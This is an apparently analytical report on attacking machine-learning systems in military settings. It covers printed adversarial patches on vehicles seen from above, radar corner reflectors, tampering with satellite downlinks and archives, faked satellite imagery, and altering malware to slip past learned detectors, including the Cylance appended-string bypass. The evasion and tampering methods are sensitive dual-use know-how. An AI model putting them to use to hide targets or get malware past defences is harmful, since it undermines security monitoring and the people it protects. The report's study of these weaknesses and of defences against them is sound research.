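The number of patch cells across each image pixel is ρ = Rg/s, where R is the number of cells across the patch, s is the patch's width in metres and g is the ground sample distance in metres. For a patch of 256 cells on a 2-metre panel, seen at 5.6 cm per pixel, ρ is 256 × 0.056 / 2, or about 7.2. Each image pixel averages a block of roughly seven by seven cells, and detail within the block disappears. At xView's 30 cm per pixel, ρ rises to 38.4.

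The number of image pixels across the panel is calculated separately, as s/g. The 2-metre panel is about 36 pixels wide at 5.6 cm per pixel and under 7 at 30 cm, so the pattern covers some 1,275 pixels in the first case and 44 in the second. A finer printer doesn't help, because it raises R and ρ together and leaves s/g unchanged. To get 36 pixels across at 30 cm, the attacker would need a panel nearly 11 metres wide.

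No car has such a panel, but a large bomber might, and the tarmac next to it does. A 40-metre aircraft is 133 pixels long at 30 cm per pixel, while a 4.5-metre car is 80 pixels long at 5.6 cm per pixel. The tests of printed patterns described below all used cars, a Jeep or model vehicles, so they may understate what an attacker could do with a large parked aircraft.

Shrestha and colleagues ran most of their tests in a simulated city. They optimised a 2-metre decal on seven virtual vehicles and tested it on three others. An attack succeeded if the model detected the vehicle in the clean image but not with the decal on. The table shows the results from almost directly overhead for a segmentation model that the attacker knew completely. The pixel sizes follow from the simulated camera's focal length.

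| Camera height | Ground per pixel | Pixels across the decal | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 2.7–4.2 cm | 75–47 | 47 of 68 |
| 30–40 m | 4.2–5.6 cm | 47–36 | 10 of 55 |
| 40–50 m | 5.6–7.0 cm | 36–28 | 4 of 60 |
| 50–63 m | 7.0–8.9 cm | 28–23 | 2 of 55 |

The attack had nearly stopped working while the decal was still more than 20 pixels wide. Success also fell with viewing angle, from 29% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. The design may explain part of the decline with height, since Shrestha and colleagues had tuned the decal for 5.6 cm pixels, and an attacker who expected a satellite would choose coarser shapes.

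In another experiment, they computed a separate printable patch for each of 24 images and scored it on that same image. All 24 attacks succeeded, and the patches erased 26% of the vehicle pixels they did not cover, compared with 3% for the decal that had to work on every vehicle. Much of the decal's weakness therefore comes from using one pattern for many vehicles, heights and positions. A parked bomber under a satellite with a known orbit varies less, so it may be easier to hide. However, the per-image results are an upper bound, because the experiment skipped the simulated printing and gave the attacker both the model and the exact image.

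### Printed patches on real cars

Du and colleagues filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They put printed patches measuring 1.19 by 0.84 metres on the roofs of their own cars, and in some street tests laid three strips on the ground around the car instead. They compared the average objectness score with and without the patches.

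In the street, the roof patches cut the detection score to between 20% and 34% of its original value, even when the cars were moving. The strips cut it to 43% for a grey car and 75% for a white one. In the car park, the roof patches cut it to 21%, 51% and 75% for three different cars. At 21%, a car that normally scores 0.9 would score about 0.19, well below the reporting threshold of 0.5. At 75%, it would score 0.67 and the detector would still report it, even though both results came from the same height.

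The physical test did not include a printed random pattern for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from the computed design and how much from covering the roof with paper. In the digital tests for the car park, random patterns cut objectness by 51% and computed ones by 88%, which suggests that covering the roof accounts for some of the reduction.

Woo and Lee studied the same setting in June 2026, again with YOLOv3, which was then eight years old. Their physical results are identical to those of Du and colleagues, whom they cite, so the paper is not independent evidence that printed patches work. Their digital tests add a third placement, with strips on only two sides of the car, and try a random pattern in each placement. Without a patch, mean average precision was 56%.

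| Placement | Cut in objectness | Precision with computed patch | Precision with random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 73% | 6% | 20% |
| Strips on three sides | 86% | 7% | 27% |
| Strips on two sides | 67% | 11% | 40% |

In the digital tests, the three strips did better on objectness and the roof patch did slightly better on precision. The roof patch clearly did better in the physical tests. Woo and Lee suggest this is because the patch moves with the car, whereas small placement errors or changes of view disturb the relation between the car and the strips around it.

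They also conclude that the computed patterns, rather than the covering itself, caused most of the fall in precision. Their figures support this for the strips on two sides but not for the roof, where a random pattern lowered precision by 36 points, from 56% to 20%, and the computed one lowered it by only another 14. This comparison matters for an armed force because a random pattern requires no knowledge of the model.

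### RAND's Jeep

The RAND study by Hartnett and colleagues also began with digital patches. The larger patches lowered mean average precision from 0.45 to 0.00 on the car images and from 0.71 to 0.02 on the Humvee. A random patch of the same size lowered the car score to 0.27 and did not change the Humvee score, so the computed patterns clearly contributed to the drop.

These patches were very large, though. At xView's resolution, the smaller version, at 160 pixels, would be 48 metres wide on the ground, and the larger one 96 metres. The team printed its main test patches on paper about 1.2 metres square, which would fill 160 pixels only if each pixel covered less than 8 mm of ground.

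A professional drone photographer then filmed a Jeep driving around a desert property in 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). Some of the patches were on the Jeep and others lay along its route. Zhang and colleagues report that the patches disturbed the detectors at low altitude, for example by causing one detector to mark the Jeep as two separate objects, but that the effect ended above about 100 feet. Hartnett and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same footage, found no frame in which a patch worked as intended, and they write that the patches caused neither missed objects nor false ones. The two accounts don't quite agree, but neither describes a patch that hid the Jeep from the detectors.

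To rule out a simple mistake, the team photographed the printed patches up close with mobile phones. The detector reported many objects that weren't there in these photos, so the patterns had survived printing. Scale was a more likely cause of the failure, since in one digital example, shrinking the patch or the image by about a tenth removed the effect completely.

The defender could exploit this by running the detector on several resized copies of each image, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. An attacker who knows about the resizing can train the patch across a range of sizes, which Du and colleagues did with some success. Hartnett and colleagues tried this with only one patch and saw no gain. They also attacked models trained for at most eight hours each, and they acknowledge that other attacks might have done better.

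An attack can fail because the attacker did a poor job. Shrestha and colleagues attacked a segmentation model whose design seemed to make it nearly immune, with a success rate of 0.5%. That figure turned out to reflect a fault in the attack's optimisation rather than the model's resistance. When they corrected the fault, the rate rose to 5.9%, which is still low.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that patches against distant sensors would have to be at least the size of football fields, and that the method suits only targets that rarely move. The size claim seems too strong as a general rule, because the required size depends on the ground sample distance, not directly on the camera's distance. The 11-metre panel in the calculation above would look as sharp at 30 cm per pixel as a 2-metre decal does at 5.6 cm. But the simulated decal rarely worked at that sharpness, so 11 metres is better read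 as a minimum, which may not be enough.

### A physical test that could not settle the matter

The detectors in the September 2026 study were much harder to fool than the segmentation models. For every computed decal, Shrestha and colleagues tested an ordinary one of the same size and subtracted its success rate to get the net gain. Across four detectors, the computed decals succeeded in 3% to 7% of cases and the ordinary ones in 1% to 5%, and the net gain never exceeded 2.6 percentage points. One segmentation model showed a net gain of 60 points, but it had found only 27% of the vehicles without decals.

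They then printed the decal at reduced scale, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs, each pair showing a vehicle with and without the decal. Photographing a small model up close reproduces the geometry of a real vehicle seen from higher up. In 21 pairs, the equivalent height was within the simulated range, and the detector found the vehicle in every photograph from those pairs, with or without the decal.

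A true success rate above zero can still produce 21 failures in 21 attempts. If the rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)²¹, which drops to 5% when p is 0.133, so the study gives 0.133 as its upper bound. The simulation had predicted a success rate of 0.121, at which 21 straight failures would still happen about 7% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with a decal that never works or one that works as often as the simulation predicted.

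The upper bound may be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera poses and photographs from one pose tend to succeed or fail together. With seven attempts instead of 21, the same formula gives an upper bound of 0.35. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that settling the question would take on the order of 100 pairs, and they warn against applying their figure to full-size vehicles outdoors. The only physical success came in one of the three excluded pairs, taken at very close range, which agrees with the pattern in the simulation.

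### Video gives the defender more chances

According to Zhang and colleagues, even a patch that works 99% of the time could not hide a moving vehicle from a video camera, because the model would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for a program to track it. That is the average interval if the video runs at 30 frames a second and the patch fails in one frame in a hundred.

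A tracking program needs the patch's failures to be fairly evenly spread, and the average does not measure their spacing. If every frame were independent, the vehicle would have only a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of going unseen for ten seconds. But neighbouring frames share almost the same angle, light and distance, so a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next. If the outcome changed only once a second, the chance of going unseen for ten seconds would be 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, and the vehicle would be visible for an average of one second in every hundred. At 50 km/h, it would travel about 1.4 kilometres in those hundred seconds. Real footage probably lies between these extremes, and the camera's movement helps the defender by changing the view.

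A satellite that takes one still picture a day has far fewer chances to detect the aircraft. With the same imaginary patch, the six bombers on the airfield would have a 93% chance (0.99⁷) of staying hidden all week. No printed patch in these studies comes close to 99%, so the plan's weak point is the patch rather than the number of pictures.

### Reflectors against radar

Paint has little effect on synthetic aperture radar, which records how strongly objects reflect its pulses. An attacker can instead place a corner reflector on a vehicle. This cheap metal shape has three faces at right angles, which send the pulse straight back, so it appears as a bright spot in the image. A reflector only a foot wide can return as strong a signal as an object of 500 square metres, so the attacker avoids the size problem that defeats printed patches.

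Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in simulation. They used images from MSTAR, a public US Air Force collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. The originals show each vehicle alone in the centre of a small image, and models identify the vehicles with more than 99% accuracy. Because few public radar images show vehicles in a larger scene, the study used a version with the vehicles already pasted into wider backgrounds.

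The detector scored a mean average precision of 57% on these scenes. Its score fell to 32% with a simulated reflector in the centre of each vehicle, but stayed at 57% with reflectors scattered at random. After the team retrained the detector on images that included the reflectors, its score rose to 56%.

The fall to 32% doesn't measure how many vehicles disappeared, because an answer counted as correct only if the model both boxed the vehicle and named its type. Some of the errors may be vehicles that it found but misnamed. The retrained model's recovery was tested only with the same reflector in the same central position. An opponent could move the reflectors or use larger ones, and Zhang and colleagues expect that large enough reflectors would cover a scene completely. They still consider reflectors a poor way to hide something, because the other side could see a cluster of bright spots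 and know where to point a camera.

Transmitters that send false signals back to the radar can do more, including adding objects to the image or covering real ones, but they require precise tracking of the sensor. They deceive human analysts as well as software, so Zhang and colleagues treat this as a weakness of radar rather than of machine learning.

### Netting, tyres and decoys

Hartnett and colleagues said that a computed patch should work at least about as well as simple camouflage, but did not compare the two because their patches had failed. Netting and hangars hide an aircraft from people as well as from software. Netting is less dependable against radar, which can image through vegetation, and a hangar large enough for a heavy bomber is expensive and easy to see.

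Russia has tried a cruder method. Satellite images reported by CNN in September 2023 showed car tyres laid across the wings and fuselage of bombers at Engels air base. A NATO military official told CNN that the tyres were probably meant to protect the aircraft from drones. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. The two explanations are compatible, because some drones and missiles find their targets by matching images. But neither official gave a detection rate, and confusing a model in a missile is a different task from deceiving an analyst who looks at the same airfield every day.

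Moore's remark is plausible because Woo and Lee's random roof patterns also confused a model that had learned from uncovered vehicles. But clutter can also help the defender. One segmentation model in the September 2026 study often missed much of a box truck's plain roof, and adding a grey square on top improved the model's outline in 96% of cases. Retraining made the radar reflectors lose their effect, and tyres on an aircraft would lose theirs too if developers added pictures of tyre-covered bombers, which have been public since 2023, to the training data.

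An opponent can also make the software report false targets, such as sixty bombers where there are only six. RAND's patches were better at creating false targets than at hiding real ones. On the Humvee images, the larger patch cut mean average precision from 0.71 to 0.02, but average recall, the share of real objects that appear among the detector's boxes, only fell from 0.77 to 0.73. The detector usually still found the Humvee, but it also drew false boxes around it. Hartnett and colleagues therefore note that it makes little sense to put such a patch on a vehicle one wants to hide.

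If a patterned sheet on open ground produced 500 false reports a day and an analyst spent two minutes on each, checking them would take nearly 17 hours. So far, printed patches have produced false reports only in close-up phone photographs. Such reports would also be easy to dismiss, because an analyst who zooms in would see a coloured sheet. An inflatable aircraft fools the model because it looks like an aircraft, and it may fool the analyst for the same reason. Retraining helps less against a good decoy, because the model can learn to reject it only if it looks different from the real aircraft at 30 cm per pixel.

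## Can satellite images be altered or faked before the model sees them?

Printing and distance weaken a pattern applied to an aircraft, but neither hinders an opponent who alters the image after the satellite has taken it. The opponent could try this at several points on the image's way to the model. Software on the satellite processes the sensor's readings, and a transmitter sends them by radio to a ground station during a pass that typically lasts less than ten minutes. The station turns the signal into an image file for an archive. If a company owns the satellite, it delivers a copy to its military customer, whose software cuts the image into tiles for the model.

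| Step | Who could change the image | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A state that points a laser or radio transmitter at the satellite | A line of sight, but no break-in |
| Onboard processing | Someone who can run code on the satellite | Valid or stolen credentials, or tampering before launch |
| Downlink | Someone with a transmitter near the ground station | Radio equipment, knowledge of the signal format and a link without authentication |
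| Ground station and archive | A member of staff or a network intruder | Permission to change stored files |
| Commercial supplier | The same, or a government that puts pressure on the company | Control of the copy that goes to the customer |
| Analyst's system | An intruder, or the author of software that the system uses | A foothold in the military network |

### From the sensor to the analyst

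Lasers can blind an imaging satellite, as Shigol, Peled and colleagues note in *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems*, a paper from the February 2026 SpaceSec workshop. Radio interference can also affect radar satellites. The chief executive of Capella Space, which operates them, told Via Satellite in 2024 that the company had seen interference with its imaging data. These methods mostly spoil the image, so the analyst can tell that something is wrong.

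Malicious code on the satellite can alter images more selectively. In April 2023 the defence company Thales attacked OPS-SAT, a European Space Agency (ESA) demonstration satellite, with ESA's agreement. According to SatNews (2023), four researchers used standard access rights to take control of the satellite's application environment, then exploited several vulnerabilities to insert malicious code. Thales reports that this let them modify the camera's images and mask chosen areas while hiding their activity from ESA. Because the team started with legitimate access, the exercise is better evidence of what an insider could do than of how an outsider would get in.

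The radio link is exposed if the satellite doesn't authenticate its data, because the receiver can't cryptographically verify who sent the signal. In *Firefly*, Salkield, Köhler and colleagues (2023) studied NASA's Terra and Aqua satellites, whose infrared readings feed a worldwide map of forest fires. An attacker near the receiving dish could transmit a stronger signal in the same format, and the station would decode it instead. The team took readings from NASA's archive, changed the infrared values and ran them through the decoding software NASA uses. They could add false fires and remove real ones. Removing fires was easier because smoothing out the infrared peaks was enough to hide them, while a false fire had to pass the software's checks, such as being on land and hotter than its surroundings.

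Salkield and colleagues estimate that the radio equipment would cost less than $1,000. They did not transmit anything, so nobody has yet confirmed this estimate against a real dish. The satellites they list as exposed are civil, mostly for weather, climate and land survey. The infrared pixels in the fire data are about a kilometre wide, far too coarse to show a bomber. Military reconnaissance satellites presumably have better protection, but that depends on keeping the keys secret, and the keys to one Korean weather satellite appeared on the website of the country's meteorological agency.

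Once the image is a file on the ground, an attacker can use the methods that work against any office network. F-Secure describes one called dependency confusion. The attacker uploads a malicious package to a public software library, giving it the same name as a company's internal package but a higher version number. The company's system may then download the malicious package instead of its own. In February 2021, researchers revealed that at least 35 large technology companies were vulnerable to this.

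### The SpaceSec risk scores

Shigol and colleagues tried to measure the risk to machine learning in satellite systems. They collected uses of machine learning from the literature, matched them with types of attack, and scored five of the uses with FRAME, a general method for assessing such risks. A language model guides the system's owner through a questionnaire, and FRAME combines the answers with the success rates of published attacks.

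They added weights for how easily an attacker can reach the model. User equipment has a weight of 1.0, the ground segment 0.7, the payload 0.4, and the core systems that run the satellite 0.1. For ownership, the weight is 0.2 for government, 0.5 for commercial operators, and 0.8 for private and research operators. They acknowledge that these weights are judgements, not measured probabilities. When they tried other plausible weights, the scores changed, but attacks on integrity, which make a model produce wrong outputs, stayed at the top.

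Beam control on a geostationary communications satellite scored highest for integrity attacks (9.03), followed by frequency allocation (8.93), interference detection (8.34), satellite health monitoring (7.23) and jamming avoidance (6.97). The abstract describes the last two, telemetry-based fault detection and anti-jamming, as especially vulnerable, although they scored lowest. Poisoning was the most common threat and requires influence over the data used for training or retraining. Evasion requires control of an input, and model theft requires access to the model's outputs.

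None of the five uses involves finding objects in images. A separate table covers that use, and it rates sensor spoofing as highly relevant but adversarial examples as having little or no relevance, even though the paper elsewhere describes image models as vulnerable to adversarial examples. The assessment is therefore a weak guide to the danger for a model that finds aircraft. Its ranking of the ground segment as easier to reach than the satellite is more useful, because it fits the cases above.

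### Editing pixels instead of tarmac

An attacker who can edit the image file avoids the losses that made RAND's printed patches fail, and even small gradient-based changes reach the model intact. The attacker can also exploit the way software prepares images for a model. F-Secure's doctored picture of a car park looks half empty only after software has shrunk it. An attacker who can reach the file before then can use this method to mislead a trained model as well as to corrupt its training data. In F-Secure's example, the picture shrinks from 2048 by 1294 pixels to 256 by 162. If the software keeps one pixel from each block of eight by eight, the attacker needs to change at most 1 pixel in 64. The model's owner can defend against this by averaging the pixels in each block, or by enlarging the shrunken picture and comparing it with the original.

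An intruder could more simply paste empty tarmac over the bombers. This requires no knowledge of the model and also deceives an analyst who opens the image, whereas a computed perturbation leaves the six bombers visible. The perturbation's one advantage for the attacker is that an investigator who later finds the bombers in the archived image will probably blame a poor model rather than suspect tampering.

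Zhang and colleagues object that anyone inside the network could do far more damage than they could by altering pixels. This objection is convincing against computed perturbations, because an intruder who can write to the image has little need of them, but it is less convincing against altered images in general. In the NASA case, the attacker would control a radio signal and have no account on the network. Salkield and colleagues found that such an attacker could also crash the decoding software, because one program accepted packets of only two lengths and failed on any other. A crash loses the fire data, but the operators can see that it has happened, whereas they may not notice false data.

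Some kinds of access let an attacker do more than alter images. The same software had flaws that might let an attacker run code, and an intruder in a military network could steal the archive or disable the system. A more robust model would prevent none of this. Even a model that resists small perturbations would report no bombers if somebody had removed them from the image.

### The fake picture of a bombed base

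Unlike a perturbation, a fabricated scene has to look right to people. Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset*, built 30 such fakes at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Some contain pieces of other satellite images, and in others a generative model drew a new object such as an aeroplane or a building. Because an object such as an aeroplane has a known length, they matched the new object's size in metres to that of the real one. They also chose a sensible place for each object by hand, which limited how many fakes they could make.

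People who make propaganda can be less careful. The Tehran Times, a state-aligned English-language newspaper, posted pictures on X that supposedly showed a US radar in Qatar before and after Iran destroyed it. AI Incident Database's *Tehran Times* entry dates the incident to 28 February 2026. The post had more than 950,000 views, according to DW's *Fact check* (2026). *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reports that the manipulated picture reached millions as it spread in several languages.

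Fact-checkers traced the "before" picture to Google Earth. It showed a US naval base in Bahrain on 10 February 2025, a year before the war. Cars were in identical positions in the "after" picture, which is very unlikely if it was taken a year later, after a missile strike. *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (Summers, 2026) reports that the "after" picture also had buildings at its edges that were missing from the "before" picture. Google's detection tool also found a SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI places in the images it makes.

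Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain, and genuine images from Planet Labs and Airbus showed damage there. An analyst who checked only whether the base had been hit would therefore have found support for the fake. But the details of the damage in the fake were wrong, and the analyst would need accurate details to judge which equipment still worked.

Whoever made the picture did not need to break into a satellite, a ground station or an archive, because the original was public and the fake was posted publicly. The case is therefore evidence about public imagery, not about whether anyone can alter the images a force receives from its own satellites. A military system could still take in such a picture if it collects open-source material. Impersonation can also make a fake look credible. DW found an account that used stolen logos to pose as the Chinese imagery company MizarVision and posted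 fake pictures of burning oil facilities in Qatar.

### Signatures, custody records and watermarks

Satellite operators can protect an image by signing it. A computer calculates a short digest of the file and signs the digest with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing a single pixel makes the check fail. If Terra signed its data, a ground station could reject a false transmission, and scientists could still read the open broadcast. But cryptographic hardware for space costs money and uses power, and operators can't add it to satellites already in orbit.

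A signature proves only that a file has not changed since someone signed it. Malicious code like that on OPS-SAT could mask an airfield before the satellite signs the image. Ordinary processing, such as correcting or cropping an image, also changes pixels, so each organisation in the chain has to check the previous signature and add its own. An ESA project called SITH proposes to record every organisation that has handled a piece of satellite data and to rate each one's trustworthiness from background checks and certifications. A customer could use this record to find out whom to ask about a suspicious image, but it would not reveal an intruder at a supplier with good ratings.

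For older satellites, Salkield and colleagues recommend measures that need changes only at the ground station. Several stations can compare what they received, which would force an attacker to deceive each one separately. Besides NASA's main archive, 168 stations already receive the fire sensor's data. A station can also learn the small quirks of a satellite's transmitter and reject signals that lack them. However, *SATversary* (2025) found that an attacker who can alter the station's stored examples can add their own transmitter to them, after which false messages keep passing the check. The study also found that a model trained to improve spoofing could detect spoofed signals, even from a transmitter it had never encountered.

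Unlike signatures, which identify genuine images, watermarks identify fakes. SynthID helped expose the Tehran Times picture because whoever made the picture had used a Google tool. A hostile state can use a freely available generator that adds no watermark, or paste in damage by hand, so the absence of a SynthID watermark is no evidence that an image is real. Somebody could also run a genuine photograph through Google's tool to discredit it with the watermark.

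### Detectors for generated images

A forensic detector is an attack detector that looks for traces left by image generators, such as unusual textures or noise. High scores on older tests are weak evidence that a detector is useful, because many of the fakes in those tests are blurred or warped, and some contain web logos. Some test material is also dated. *SFNet* (2025), which presents a detector for forged satellite and aerial images, produced one of its datasets with Stable Diffusion 1.4, a generator from 2022.

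Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, built a harder test from six collections of real images and eight recent generators. They trained five detectors on part of it, then tested them on images from generators not used in training and on real images from new sources. The fakes were entirely generated, rather than real images edited in places.

| Detector | Fakes caught, known generators | Fakes caught, new generators | Real images wrongly flagged, known sources | Real images wrongly flagged, new sources |
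|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 79% | 1% | 18% |
| Co-SPY | 100% | 83% | 10% | 46% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 72% | 1% | 7% |
| SimLBR | 95% | 78% | 7% | 21% |
| UnivFD | 75% | 72% | 45% | 32% |

The last column matters most for a large archive. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 images a day from new sources and ten of them are fake. DINOv3-sup, which has the fewest false alarms, would catch about seven fakes and wrongly flag about 700 real images, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be correct. An agency should do better if it trains on images from its own satellites, but it can't choose which generator an opponent uses. An opponent with a copy of the detector could also make ten fakes and keep one that passes. If the detector has a 72% chance of catching each fake, independently of the others, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.72¹⁰) that at least one gets through.

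Training on more images did not make detectors reliable on unfamiliar collections. RSFAKE-1M, a 2025 collection, has a million images, about 50 times as many as GDD. After training on RSFAKE-1M, the detector AIDE reached 98% accuracy on that collection but only 68% on GDD. Detectors trained on GDD, which is more varied, did better on unfamiliar collections on average.

Hiding six bombers requires changing only a small part of an image. At 30 cm per pixel, a square around a 40-metre aircraft covers about 17,700 pixels, so six squares make up roughly a thousandth of an image of 100 million pixels. Arndt and colleagues tested TruFor, a program that tries to mark altered pixels, and scored it from 0 to 1 by how well its marks matched the real edits. After training on an older collection, it scored 0.95 on that collection and 0.27 on GDD. Training on GDD raised the GDD score to 0.80, but this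 test involved only types of edit included in its training data. Objects copied from elsewhere in the same image were among the hardest edits to find. Covering an aircraft with tarmac from the same image would be an edit of this kind, and the tarmac would match the rest of the image in sensor, light and season.

### A second satellite

Besides using forensic detectors, which look for traces of editing, an analyst can check the scene against a second image. When pictures spread online that seemed to show the terminal of Niamey airport in Niger on fire, the satellite company Vantor used its own images to help confirm that the pictures were fake, as Chopra reports. An opponent who has corrupted one supplier's archive would have to make matching changes to another's. The second image has to come from a different satellite, because two ground stations that receive the same altered image from one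 satellite will have matching copies.

The main weakness of checking one satellite's image against another's is timing. If the second satellite passes a day later and finds six bombers where the first image showed none, they may have landed in between. Cloud can block an optical satellite, and a radar image is harder to compare with a photograph. Commercial images can also become scarce when they are needed. DW reports that many suppliers restricted public access to high-resolution images during the war with Iran to prevent their use for targeting, and that fakes increasingly filled the gap. An armed force with its own satellites or a contract for priority access would be less affected than a journalist. But even two unaltered images taken minutes apart will both show an inflatable bomber, so comparing them won't expose the decoy.

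## Can malware be altered to get past a learned detector?

A malware writer controls everything the detector reads, unlike an opponent who paints an aircraft or tampers with a satellite image. The main constraint is that the altered file must still run and do its damage.

Armed forces encounter such files on individual computers, where endpoint software scans programs, and in email attachments, which a mail gateway scans before delivery. On an isolated network, malware may arrive on a USB stick or with a software update, and the detector there can't consult its vendor's servers. Intelligence staff also examine captured laptops and drives, which may contain malware left by the previous owner.

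None of the experiments described below tested a detector in military service. Even commercial products are hard to study, because vendors keep the designs secret and outsiders can only infer them, as *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) points out. Some of the research has official links. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset of malicious and harmless files, and its copyright notice says that at least one contributor worked for or with the US government. Brink and colleagues wrote about attacks on learned detectors with defence in mind, but their main example recognises malicious internet domains, not files. Neither paper identifies the detectors used by any armed force.

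### Scoring a file with and without running it

A Windows program has a fixed layout. Headers at the start specify how Windows should load it, an import table lists the system functions it calls, and sections hold the code, text and pictures. Extra bytes may follow the last section, and Windows ignores them when it loads the program.

A static detector classifies the file from this material without running it. One type turns the file into a list of measurements. EMBER2024 uses 2,568 numbers per Windows program, which cover the frequency of each byte value, the imported functions, the details of any digital signature and the presence of 76 text patterns. The model is a large set of small decision trees. Each tree tests a few of the numbers and raises or lowers the score slightly. Another type is a neural network that processes the raw bytes. MalConv, an early example, takes in about two million.

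A behaviour-based detector runs a program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records which files the program opens, which functions it calls and which machines it contacts. A model then classifies this record. This can catch a program that unpacks or downloads its harmful code only once it is running. However, some malware detects the sandbox and does nothing, or waits until the test ends.

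Running programs is also slow. In experiments by Ponte and colleagues, emulating a file took about 8.1 seconds, while extracting its static measurements took 0.26 seconds. Products therefore tend to check first for signatures, which are byte patterns from known malware, then apply a static model, and run only the files that remain in doubt.

### Labels from other antivirus products

EMBER2024 contains 3.2 million files that first appeared on VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. VirusTotal is a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it. They labelled it harmless if no product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after its first appearance, and discarded the cases in between. The delay matters because verdicts change as vendors update their products.

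A state's custom-made implant may escape these products for longer than that. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a program that steals data from Macs. Someone uploaded it to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026, and 32 days later no static engine there had flagged it. Had EMBER2024 included Mac programs, a re-scan at the minimum interval would have labelled this one harmless, and a model would have learned from it accordingly. The dataset therefore says least about the malware that a military most needs to catch. (An attacker could also corrupt the labels deliberately by submitting misleading files.)

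Joyce and colleagues trained a decision-tree model on the first 52 weeks of files and tested it on the next 12. It caught 94.5% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%. They also assembled a challenge set of 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal had flagged at first. The model's score on a precision-recall measure fell from 0.997 to 0.572 with the challenge set. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more malware with fewer false alarms.

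That fall overstates the difference because the measure depends on how rare malware is in the test. The ordinary test had equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, while the challenge test had 48 harmless files for each malicious one. A fairer measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one. It fell from 99.7% to 95.4%, so the model misranked 4.6% of these pairs instead of 0.3%, about 15 times as often.

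Rarity doesn't explain everything, though. Joyce and colleagues also tested the model on 75 malware families that were absent from the training data. Malware was even rarer in this test, with 112 harmless files for each malicious one, yet the precision-recall score was 0.90. The files that had evaded antivirus products were harder for the model than entirely new families.

Malware changes over time, causing concept drift, but the evidence on how quickly this happens is mixed. Joyce and colleagues saw little decline in performance over their 12 test weeks. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, trained 30 static detectors on files from 2017 or earlier and tested them on programs dated 2019 to 2022. The best detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed malware and false alarms, fell from 0.99 to 0.78, and MalConv's fell from 0.99 to 0.52. Some of this drop may have occurred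 because the later files came from a different collection, and malware authors can fake the dates. On an isolated network, a three-month-old detector may be nearly as good as a new one against familiar malware families, but one several years old probably isn't.

### Why adding is easier than removing

A malware author can meet the four conditions that Pierazzi and colleagues set for an altered object (feasible changes, intact function, plausibility and survival of preprocessing) in many ways. For a Windows program, the possible changes depend on whether the attacker has the source code. Someone with only the compiled program can append bytes, insert sections or fill unused gaps without affecting what it does. Removing a system function that the program needs usually requires the source code, which criminals who rent their malware may not have.

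Plausibility is a weak constraint on altered malware. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) notes that victims don't look at a program's bytes, so an attacker can make very large changes. Doubling a program's size may go unnoticed, while a comparable change to a photograph would be obvious. Preprocessing can be a bigger obstacle. If a mail gateway cuts off everything after a program's last section, appended text never reaches the model, although an inserted section still does. The Android apps that Pierazzi and colleagues altered under these constraints got past even a classifier hardened against manipulation.

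Suppose a detector adds 0.5 to a file's score for each of two suspicious functions, one that records keystrokes and one that writes into another program's memory. It subtracts 0.1 for each phrase typical of office software, such as "print preview", and raises an alarm at 0.6. A keylogger with both functions scores 1.0. If its author appends five office phrases, which Windows never reads, the score drops to 0.5 and the file gets past the detector. Removing one of the functions would also lower the score to 0.5, but the keylogger would lose the ability either to record keystrokes or to hide inside another program.

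### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber did much the same to a commercial product, Cylance PROTECT. They analysed its neural network and found a strong bias towards a particular video game. According to SC World, Cylance's programmers had put some of the game's files on a list of approved software, perhaps to prevent false alarms. The researchers copied text from the game's main program and added it to the end of malware files.

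TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that Skylight's method worked on all of the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) cites a success rate of about 85%, while Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. Even at 50%, an attacker with several malicious programs would soon have one that got past the detector. Finding the weakness took expertise, but anyone who could append text to a file could then use it.

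Cylance issued a patch within three days of learning about the problem. The patch added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center doubted that this was enough and expected the remaining features to give attackers plenty of ways to evade the detector. The patch installed automatically only on computers that connected to Cylance's servers, so an isolated network would have remained exposed until someone installed the update manually.

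Competitions to evade malware detection models followed, including one that Microsoft announced in 2021. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues used one of the organisers' models from an earlier competition's public repository as a stand-in target for some of their 2026 attacks.

### Detectors whose score can't fall

Cylance removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, but a detector can also use features an attacker can change, as long as the available changes never help the attacker. In the keylogger example, the detector's developer could stop subtracting from the score for office phrases. The keylogger would then score 1.0 no matter how much text its author appended. A detector is monotonic if its score can never fall when one of its measurements rises.

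Gimenez and colleagues define a robust detector as one that satisfies

f(φ(P)) ≥ τ ⟹ f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ

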